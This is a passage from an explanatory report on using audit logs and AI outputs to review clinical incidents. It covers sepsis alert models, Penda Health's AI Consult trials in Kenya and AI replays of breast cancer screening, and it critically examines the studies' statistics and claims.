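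They then checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false warnings for every correct one. The first method had given a higher AUC because it ignored false warnings given to a sepsis patient earlier in the stay, and because most patients without sepsis went home within a few hours, which left little time for false alarms. At the four health systems in the larger study, a similar change of method reduced the AUC much less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. The lack of retraining may be one reason for the difference.

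Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat warnings to reduce the burden on staff. In Boston, however, muting the model for eight hours after each warning reduced its AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false warnings were hiding later correct ones. If a doctor dismisses a warning at 20:00 and the patient deteriorates at 02:00, the display log will show no warning at that time, and reviewers would have to look back six hours to learn why.

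### Who answers a warning, and when

The Michigan researchers studied warnings that nobody saw. Researchers at Johns Hopkins could also study clinicians' responses, because their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a learned model, flags a patient and prompts a clinician to record whether the patient has sepsis.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) summarises two years of use of the TREWS sepsis alert system at five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 visits and issued 31,591 warnings, which flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the warnings, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

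This response rate is unusually high for decision support, probably in part because TREWS flagged fewer than 7% of visits and alerted only after a sign of organ trouble that clinicians could verify. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, who valued being able to ask the developers questions and adjust the system to their patients. Most didn't understand how the model worked and didn't mind. But Suchi Saria, who helped develop TREWS and co-wrote the research, also founded a company that markets the technology, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

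In the logs, 80% of the 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the warning received a prompt evaluation, meaning within three hours. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to respond promptly than others, and so were clinicians who had recently used the tool. Prompt responses were also more likely on the day shift and for patients over 70. They were less likely when there had been many warnings in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue. A high number of admissions made no significant difference.

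Clinicians responded promptly to 2,463 warnings about patients who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days, but 712 of those responses (29%) were dismissals. Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and for patients who were younger, lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways.

The researchers treat these dismissals as incorrect, but they knew how each case had turned out. A doctor facing a young patient without a fever may have had good reason to doubt the warning, in which case the dismissal was not a missed step. The log also leaves out anything the doctor did outside the tool, such as asking a nurse to check the patient again.

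### Prompt responses and survival

When a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours, the median time from warning to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis, after adjustment for differences between the groups. A companion study, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose warning was confirmed promptly, also after adjustment.

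The adjustment is essential because prompt responses can appear to save lives even when they have no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, of whom 600 are simpler cases and 400 are complex. However quickly clinicians respond, 5% of the simpler patients and 25% of the complex ones die. The simpler cases are easier to recognise, so clinicians respond promptly to 80% of them but only 30% of the complex ones.

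| | Prompt response | Deaths | Late response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler patients | 480 | 24 (5%) | 120 | 6 (5%) |
| Complex patients | 120 | 30 (25%) | 280 | 70 (25%) |
| All patients | 600 | 54 (9%) | 400 | 76 (19%) |

Overall mortality is 9% after a prompt response and 19% after a late one. The whole difference is due to confounding, because the late group contains far more complex patients. Among simpler patients, mortality is the same after a prompt response as after a late one, and this is also true among complex patients.

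That comparison works only if the records show which patients are complex. Suppose they identify a random half of the 400 complex patients and list the other 200 as simple. Among the 800 patients recorded as simple, mortality would be 7.2% after a prompt response and 15.8% after a late one. Adjusting for recorded complexity would shrink the overall gap only from ten percentage points to about seven, even though the true effect is zero.

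The Johns Hopkins researchers had far more detail about their patients than this, so their result is better evidence than a raw comparison. But their logs give reason for caution, because clinicians more often dismissed warnings for patients who were severely ill in other ways or lacked typical symptoms, which put those patients in the comparison group. Doctors at the bedside may also notice confusion or mottled skin that never enters the record, and this may affect how they respond to the warning.

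A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which patients get a warning. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. For half, a sepsis warning appeared in the record and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department, but it suggests that warnings can help when a hospital also changes which staff receive them.

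Other, weaker evidence also links alerts to lower mortality. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, with no clear change in admissions to intensive care. At one American centre that introduced the original Epic model, mortality among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Any other improvements there over the same period could have contributed.

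Reviewers cannot tell from an average benefit, even a real one, whether a particular death was preventable. In the TREWS study, prompt confirmation of an alert was associated with a relative reduction in mortality of 18.7%. If prompt confirmation caused all of that reduction, it would have prevented about one in five of the deaths among patients who did not receive it, but reviewers could not identify those deaths from the logs.

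### What audit logs reveal about workload

When a clinician has missed or dismissed a warning, reviewers will want to know how busy that person was. Reviewers can measure this in several ways from audit logs, and the simplest measure is time spent in the record. Researchers calculate it by adding up the gaps between log entries, ignoring any gap longer than a chosen limit because they assume the person had left the screen.

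The choice of limit can matter a lot. In the invented case from the start, the doctor dismissed the warning at 02:35. The audit log for the 15 minutes before that might read as follows.

| Time | Record | Gap since last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:20:00 | Patient A | |
| 02:21:10 | Patient A | 1 min 10 s |
| 02:24:40 | Patient B | 3 min 30 s |
| 02:25:00 | Patient B | 20 s |
| 02:34:00 | Man with suspected sepsis | 9 min |
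| 02:35:00 | Man with suspected sepsis | 1 min |

The doctor spent 1 minute 20 seconds in the record when the limit was one minute, six minutes when it was five, and the full 15 minutes when it was ten.

The log also shows that she switched between patients twice in 15 minutes. Frequent switching suggests interruptions, which make it easier to lose track of a task, but some switching is deliberate, such as when a doctor checks every patient's new blood results in one pass.

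Reviewers can look for bottlenecks by dividing a patient's wait into stages. The man waited 23 minutes from the warning until the doctor opened his record, another 2 hours 18 minutes until she ordered antibiotics, and 28 minutes more for the first dose. The middle stage made up nearly three-quarters of the delay. If the same calculation for 200 patients showed that the wait between order and first dose was usually the longest, the hospital would do better to examine the pharmacy than the doctors' response to warnings. Queues of unread messages or unfilled orders, such as the inboxes that researchers reconstructed in Massachusetts, provide similar evidence.

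After-hours work is activity outside a clinician's scheduled shift. Measuring it requires an accurate rota, since 02:35 is after hours for a day doctor but not for a night doctor on shift. Measurements based on computer activity also miss anyone who stays late at a bedside without using a computer.

Few log studies have checked how well such measures match what an observer would see. The measures should be most reliable for work at a screen, such as writing notes and answering messages. They are least reliable in an emergency. If the doctor in the invented case spent two hours at a cardiac arrest, the log would show a long gap in activity during the busiest part of her night.

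Reviewers can also misjudge staff workload if they look only at the number of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that when COVID-19 reached the 24 hospitals, the daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the number of inpatients fell by 35%.

Audit logs don't capture some of the work that alerts create. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. This is one nurse's estimate, and his employer says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. An audit log might show when a nurse recorded a check, but it would not show which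 patient the nurse had left to do it.

### Three million alerts at Vanderbilt

Hospitals can also use logs to reduce the workload. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center analysed 2,991,823 alerts of many kinds from 2019 and 2020. They trained a model to predict whether a user would accept an alert, based on the patient, the user and the situation. The model predicted this well, with an AUC of 0.92.

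The researchers used the predictions to find out when alerts were pointless. They identified which features drove the model's predictions and turned the results into suggested changes to the alerts' rules. For example, a rule might stop recommending cholesterol tests for hospice patients. They then compared the suggestions with changes the hospital had already made and asked the staff responsible for the alerts about the rest. They judged 96 suggestions helpful, and these would have prevented 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total.

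People had to check the model's suggestions because it learned what users did, even when they should have done something else. At UCSF, such a model might have suggested removing the overdose warnings. Some of Vanderbilt's suggestions pointed to workflow or training problems that changing a rule would not solve.

A 9.3% reduction is useful, but it would leave more than 2.7 million alerts over the two years. The researchers estimated the reduction from past data, so the study doesn't show whether users would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

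### The dialysis patient in Nevada

Overriding a sepsis alert can protect the patient. Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

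Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Published accounts of the treatment differ. According to the Associated Press story that Manila Bulletin carried as *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient received a slow infusion of fluid after the doctor intervened. Both versions appear to rely on Hart, and the hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on specific cases. The woman's medication record would show what she received and when.

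Neither account mentions whether she had sepsis. If she did, the flag was correct and Hart was still right to question the fluids, because the danger came from a protocol that attached the same treatment to every flag. Retraining the model to produce fewer false alarms would not have helped her. A better remedy would be to require a check for kidney failure before anyone orders fluids. Reviewers would also want to know whether her dialysis was in the record when the flag appeared. One doctor interviewed by Henry and colleagues said TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see", and Hart learned about the catheter by looking at the patient.

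A hospital that measured compliance from its logs alone would find a sepsis flag, a protocol that called for fluids, and a nurse who did not give them, and could easily count this as a missed step. According to Hart, it was a near miss because staff almost failed to check whether the standard treatment was safe for this patient.

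## AI Consult in Kenya: patient-safety reports checked against logged advice

Advice from a language model is harder to check than a sepsis score, which a hospital can compare with whether the patient developed sepsis. The advice may concern any part of a visit, and somebody has to read it and decide whether it was right. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has stored such advice for tens of thousands of visits, including many in which the clinician never saw it. When a patient came to harm, Penda's reviewers could look up what the software had advised during the visit.

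### How the software works and what it stores

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and manages patients independently. The software, AI Consult, comments on the officer's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. It sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

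| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician may open or leave |
| Red | A safety-critical concern | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although the stool test had found no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert against its use, but could have acknowledged the alert and kept the prescription. Whenever the notes change, the model runs again and may return a different colour. Penda calls a visit "left in red" if the last output in any category was red.

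Penda's managers can see what the model received, what it returned and the final notes for more than 8,000 outputs a day, so reviewers have an AI output log and a chart. At first they had no record of whether clinicians had acknowledged the red pop-ups, the kind of evidence a display log would provide.

Reviewers also need to consider when an alert arrived. An alert that arrives after the patient has left the room can't easily change the treatment, but in the log it looks the same as one that arrived in time. Some clinicians were used to typing their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

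### The silent group

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda showed the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software stored its outputs without displaying them. The study included 57 clinicians with alerts and 49 without. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups, 20,589 visits with alerts and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the group with alerts as 20,859, which would match the reported total, so the 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

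OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of its staff were among the 18 authors. Another ten worked for Penda. Both organisations had reason to hope for a good result.

Silent mode gives reviewers unusually clean evidence of what the software would have advised. The version in use that day produced the output from the information typed by that point, and nobody could adjust it after learning what happened to the patient. The output also can't have influenced the clinician. Because the software runs on every visit, reviewers also get a base rate. But silent mode can't show how the clinician would have responded to the advice.

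Clinicians who could see the alerts often didn't act on them. During the first month, which Penda treated as an induction period, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in red. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and rankings. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the silent group.

A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better care, since a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes. So 108 physicians also rated 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period, after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. When OpenAI models rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this reduction may be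 larger because a language model was grading notes that clinicians had revised in response to a language model.

The physicians' ratings also show how much a colour reveals about a visit.

| Last output | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

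Errors in diagnosis or treatment were more likely when the output for that category was red, but physicians found no diagnostic error in about half the visits that ended in red for diagnosis. They found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended in green for treatment. For tests, the likelihood of an error did not clearly differ by colour. A red output gives an incident reviewer reason to look closely at a decision, but it does not establish that the decision was wrong.

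### Twelve safety reports

Any Penda staff member can file a patient-safety report, including for a near miss. The customer service team often files one after a patient is harmed. During the study, staff filed 12 reports, five about patients in the silent group and seven about patients whose clinicians had alerts. The groups were similar in size, and chance would often produce a seven-to-five split, so these totals don't show whether the alerts made care safer or more dangerous.

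Korom and colleagues compared each patient-safety report with AI Consult's logged advice. Their findings correspond to the links between information and action that a reviewer would trace in any incident.

| Where the sequence broke | Silent group | Group with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff never entered the necessary detail, or the patient left before care was complete | 2 | 1 |
| The software had the information but missed the problem | 0 | 3 |
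| The software produced a relevant red alert that nobody could see | 3 | 0 |
| The software produced a relevant alert, but the clinician did not see it or did not act on it | 0 | 3 |

In the first row, better alerts would not have helped, because the software only has the notes to work from. The software missed three problems: a child's wrongly diagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. Fixing those misses would require improving the model or its instructions, and retraining clinicians to obey alerts would not help.

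All three of these misses were in the group with alerts. That could be chance, but it is also to be expected, because when a visible alert leads a clinician to correct a mistake, the patient usually comes to no harm and nobody files a report. The remaining reports will over-represent mistakes the software can't detect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one successful alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. Safety reports would probably not reveal that visit, and neither would a search limited to red alerts.

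In the silent group, the three hidden alerts concerned anaemia that staff had not investigated, an unsafe prescription for a newborn, and chest pain whose danger the clinician had not recognised. These clinicians never received the alerts, so they could not have overridden them. They may still have missed a step, but reviewers would have to establish that from the patient's symptoms, the test results, and what a clinical officer should know.

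### The two deaths

The patient with chest pain, a young adult with a fast pulse, died. The software had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Whether a closer examination would have saved the patient depends on what was wrong and whether a hospital could have treated it in time.

The other death was of an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The clinician was in the group with alerts, and the software produced several red alerts advising staff to reassess the infant's breathing and give oxygen. Korom and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the clinician saw or acknowledged them. The visit took place early in the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements.

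OpenAI confirms that the software sometimes ran inconsistently in those weeks. Clinicians also reported delays. The software slowed as more of them used it at once, and Penda had to rewrite the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

At least three explanations therefore fit the infant's log: the pop-up never appeared, it appeared after the clinician had moved on, or the clinician acknowledged it and carried on. The first two point to a software fault, and only the third involves a clinician's response to the advice. Korom and colleagues conclude from the safety reports that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases. That may be true of other reports, but their account of the infant doesn't show that it happened in that case.

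A reviewer who knew that the pop-up required clinicians to acknowledge every red alert, but not that the alerts were unreliable that month, would naturally make the mistake of assuming that the clinician had seen this one. Penda was also still revising the model's instructions at the time, so reviewers would need the wording in use that day as well as the model's version.

The oxygen reading may be more useful to reviewers than the alerts. The software relies on what staff type, so someone had presumably measured the infant's oxygen and entered it before any alert appeared. Reviewers could ask who took the reading, whether that person told the clinician, and whether the clinic had oxygen available. These questions would matter just as much at a clinic without AI.

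### Could the advice have prevented harm?

Korom and colleagues judge that advice might have prevented harm in six of the 12 reports, and call both deaths "potentially preventable with correct AI Consult use". This goes further than their detailed findings support. For the silent group, they found only that visible alerts, if followed, might have prevented the lapse in care, and preventing a lapse doesn't always prevent the harm.

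One test of such a claim is how often the same kind of alert appears when nothing goes wrong. About 40% of visits in the silent group ended in red. If safety reports had no connection with red alerts, each of the group's five reports would still have about a 40% chance of containing one. The probability that exactly *k* of the five do is

C(5, *k*) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* reports from five. This gives 0.230 for three reports, 0.077 for four and 0.010 for five. Three or more of the five would therefore contain a red alert about 32% of the time by chance.

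Even 40% may be too low, because it includes only visits in which the last output was red, while the reviewers seem to have considered any red alert during the visit. In the silent group, 45% to 50% of visits had a red first output in at least one category. Some of these alerts cleared without anyone seeing them, presumably because the clinician then typed the missing information. At a base rate of 50%, three or more matches in five would occur by chance half the time.

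However, the reviewers counted a red alert only if its advice addressed the problem behind the report, so an alert about a missing temperature would not have counted for the patient with chest pain. Alerts that specific must be less common than red alerts in general, and the probability of three chance matches falls quickly as such alerts become rarer.

| Share of comparable visits with such an alert | Chance of three or more in five reports |
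|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

The three matches are therefore better evidence than a bare count of red alerts would be, but how much better depends on a base rate that nobody has measured. Penda could estimate it from its logs. For the patient with chest pain, Penda could take 100 other silent-group adults who had chest pain and a fast pulse but recovered, and count how many had a red alert asking for a closer examination. If only five did, the software had picked out an unusual patient, whereas 80 would mean the alert was routine. The alert might still have been good advice for all 80, but acting on it would mean examining or referring many people to help one, and clinicians would soon get used to seeing it.

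The judgement of relevance also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that the patient had come to harm, which invites hindsight bias. Penda's clinical quality team, which reviews all safety reports, had also drawn up the software's specifications. For patients whose clinicians had alerts, reviewers considered both whether the advice could have prevented harm and whether it had caused it, but for the silent group the study describes only the first question. Hidden advice can't have hurt anyone, but some of it might have if a clinician had followed it, and a fair estimate of the software's value would subtract those cases.

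Relevant advice prevents harm only if it reaches the clinician in time and changes the treatment, and the new treatment works. Judging by the left-in-red rates, visible alerts seem to have made little difference in February and later to have halved the share of visits ending in red. If clinicians had acted on half of the three hidden alerts, and acting had averted the harm half the time (this second figure is only illustrative), the expected number of patients spared would be 3 × ½ × ½, or 0.75, even with relevant advice in all three cases.

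OpenAI writes that advice "could potentially have prevented harm if available or heeded" in several cases. This assumes that clinicians would have acted on the advice, but getting them to act was the step Penda found hardest. England's framework leaves preventability out of incident reviews. From Penda's logs, reviewers could make a narrower statement with much more confidence, such as "the software produced relevant advice during the visit, and the clinician had no way of seeing it."

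### How often reviewers agree

All these findings depend on reviewers' opinions, and the physicians who rated Penda's visits often disagreed. Two of them independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel reviewing medication warnings in Seoul began with similar agreement, at 0.28. Penda's raters had training, worked examples of every grade and regular opportunities to ask questions.

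Physicians found treatment errors in roughly half the visits, so two of them would agree about half the time by chance. A score of 0.22 means that they agreed about 61% of the time. If one physician considered a treatment wrong, a second would have said the same in a little over six cases out of ten.

Disagreement between reviewers matters less in a comparison of thousands of visits, because random differences affect both groups alike and tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. In a single incident, these differences can't average out. If one reviewer concludes that a clinical officer treated an infant incorrectly, another might have concluded the opposite, and the officer's career may depend on the finding. At a minimum, two people should reach their own conclusions before they discuss the case, and the final account should mention any disagreement.

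Language models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other. For errors in taking the patient's history, agreement with physicians was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between physicians. Hospitals could use models to extend such reviews to every visit. But agreement between physicians was too low to be a good standard, and a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that gave the advice.

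### An audit of the earlier version

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes Penda's first version of AI Consult, in which clinicians pressed a single button and then chose one of four kinds of feedback. The most thorough kind ran to several paragraphs. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly selected cases from the early months and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to analyse.

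*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which 30 Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, all with the most thorough kind of feedback. The physicians identified potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%. At that rate, a sample the size of Penda's 99 analysed cases would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards of harm or looked at different kinds of feedback, so a finding of "no harmful advice" depends heavily on who reviews the advice and what feedback they see.

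| Finding | Visits |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 |
| Advice led to no change in the notes | 917 |
| Potentially harmful recommendation | 115 |
| Harmful recommendation fully reflected in the final notes | 25 |
| Harmful recommendation partly reflected in the final notes | 42 |
| Risk in the first notes fully removed after the advice | 67 |
| Risk in the first notes partly removed after the advice | 51 |

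The audit's abstract makes the software look better by mistakenly counting partly mitigated risks as fully mitigated. It reports that risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 visits, or 12.1% of those in which clinicians changed their notes. But clinicians changed their notes in 552 visits, and 12.1% of 552 is 67. The detailed results show that risk was fully mitigated in 67 visits and partly mitigated in 51, and the table labels the total of 118 as "Fully OR Partially".

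The distinction between full and partial effects matters when weighing benefit against harm. Clinicians reduced a risk in 118 visits and took up harmful advice in 67, if partial effects are included in both counts. With only full effects, the figures are 67 and 25. Comparing the 67 full successes with the 67 full or partial harms would make benefit and harm look equal.

Agweyu and colleagues are more worried by the proportions. The final notes reflected 58% of the harmful recommendations, while clinicians acted on only about 22% of the beneficial ones. The kind of advice, rather than a preference for bad advice, could explain this gap. A later check of the 37 recommendations rated as major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician follows such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas following beneficial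 advice usually means changing it.

The same check found that many of the major concerns were matters of judgement. One physician contributed ten of the 37, and only a tenth of all visits had a second reviewer. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed by the 115 recommendations.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 visits, 62% of the total. Many of the original plans in these visits carried no identified risk. But in 362 of the visits, a quarter of the whole sample, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan although the software had offered helpful guidance. A reviewer should look for missed steps in those 362 visits. Even when a clinician changed a note in line with the advice, they might have been about to make that change anyway.

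### A trial and a thousand red alerts

The best evidence on patients' health comes from a randomised trial of the newer version, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with the software and 51 without it, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. They also judged that the clinician's response was not clinically justified in 716 cases (71.6%). Agweyu and colleagues published a flow diagram with counts showing which responses these were.

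| Clinician's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| All responses | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Clinicians disregarded the advice in 232 cases, but more than two-thirds of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who did part of what the software suggested, so 71.6% is not the share of red alerts they ignored. A clinician might have stopped an unnecessary antibiotic, for example, without arranging the recommended blood test. That would be a missed step only if the patient needed the test, and the label "partly" doesn't show whether they did.

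Despite these unjustified responses, the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure, which meant coming back within 14 days with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the software and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). NPR reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but 23% is the estimated decrease in the adjusted odds, and the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the software.

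The advice may still have helped patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The panel also found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the group with the software.

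The trial shows that an unresolved alert poorly predicts a patient's outcome. If a fifth of the visits with the software ended with a red alert, as in the earlier study, that would be about 940 visits. Even if all 102 of the group's treatment failures came from those visits, nearly nine in ten of the visits would have ended without a treatment failure. Most unstable aircraft approaches also end in a safe landing. A reviewer who finds a red alert in a harmed patient's record would find the same kind of alert in the records of many patients who recovered.

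Some of the unjustified responses were probably still missed steps. Prescribing a child an unnecessary antibiotic is poor care, even though it seldom brings the family back within two weeks. A clinic can therefore use a count of missed steps to find where care falls short, but not to work out how many patients were harmed.

The order in which reviewers see the evidence may also affect the count. The panel could see the software's advice when it judged clinicians' responses, and may have treated that advice as the standard for good care. It judged treatment failure without seeing the software's outputs. Reviewers could use the same safeguard when counting missed steps, by deciding from the notes what the patient needed before comparing their answer with the alert and the clinician's response.

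They would also need to verify who had received the alerts by checking a record of what appeared on the screen, not just a list of who was supposed to see them. In the trial, a temporary configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, and the researchers recorded 45 protocol violations as a result.

The time available also matters. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without, and visits with more alerts accounted for much of the difference. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. A clinician who follows the most urgent part of an alert and then calls the next patient may be neglecting the rest, or may be making a sensible choice because the waiting room is full.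 The panel's table would put both cases in the same row, so reviewers would have to find out how many people were waiting and ask the clinician about the rest of the advice.

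## Reviewing past cases with AI when the outcome is known

Penda's reviewers could read advice that the software had produced during the visit. If a hospital had no such software at the time, reviewers can do a replay, which means running a program later on the data that existed then. Breast screening is well suited to this because screening services keep their images and can find out years later which women developed cancer. But the people judging a replay usually know the outcome too, and this affects what they think of both the software and the clinicians.

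### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after readers passed the last mammogram (a breast X-ray) as normal. Rounds are two years apart in Norway and three in the United Kingdom. Sometimes the readers overlooked a visible tumour. In other cases dense tissue hid the tumour, or it had barely begun to grow.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on mammograms of 115,973 women who had attended five NHS screening services in 2015 and 2016. Over the next 39 months, 336 of the women developed an interval cancer. The system flagged 25.0% of these cases. Its mark was in the correct breast in 88.0% of the flagged cases, but on the tumour in only 58.1%. Many of the researchers work for Google.

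The position of the mark matters because doctors following up a mark in the wrong place might examine harmless tissue and send the woman home. Three other studies checked the position of the marks. *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Interval Breast Cancer Detection* (Nanaa, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used British mammograms, and *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) used Norwegian ones. *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an American study of three-dimensional mammograms.

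| Study | Interval cancers | Threshold for a flag | Flagged | Flagged with the mark on the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 336 | Flags 5.7% of women without cancer | 25% | About 15% |
| Nanaa and colleagues | 514 | Flags 4% of women without cancer | 24% | 18% |
| Koch and colleagues | 305 | Highest of ten risk scores | 40% | About 30% |
| RSNA | 224 | Flags 14% of normal screens | At least 33% | 33% |

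The threshold has a large effect on these figures. When Nanaa and colleagues lowered the threshold, the share of interval cancers flagged rose from 23.5% to 35.2% and then to 49.8%, but the software also put false marks on 10.2% and then 19.8% of the normal mammograms. In a Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38% of interval cancers were among the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores, but only 8.1% were among the top 1%. Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing a case can therefore determine whether the software flags it.

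A threshold can also go out of date. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues tested their system at two London services without letting it affect care. The threshold they had set using images from 2016 flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. As with sepsis scores, a fair replay needs the threshold that was in use on the day of the case.

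Even if the software marked the right place, that doesn't prove the readers missed anything. Four radiologists in Norway reviewed 120 of the interval cancers that had received the highest score, using the old image, the later diagnostic image and the software's marks.

| Finding | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Highest risk score | 120 |
| Mark on the tumour | 93 |
| Mark on the tumour, and at least a subtle but significant sign in the old image | 25 |
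| Mark on the tumour, and an obvious abnormality in the old image | 13 |

For 37 of the 93 correct marks, the radiologists classed the old image as normal. Nanaa and colleagues found a similar pattern: 54 of 93 correct marks were on images that an expert panel considered normal or benign. The software may have responded to something that people can't see. That would be a good reason to buy it, but a poor reason to criticise the original readers, who didn't have its output and could not have seen the sign without it.

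### "The AI would have caught it"

A hypothetical screening service examines 100,000 women, and 200 of them later develop an interval cancer. When an AI reviews the past cases, it flags 30% of those 200 women and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | 60 | 140 | 200 |
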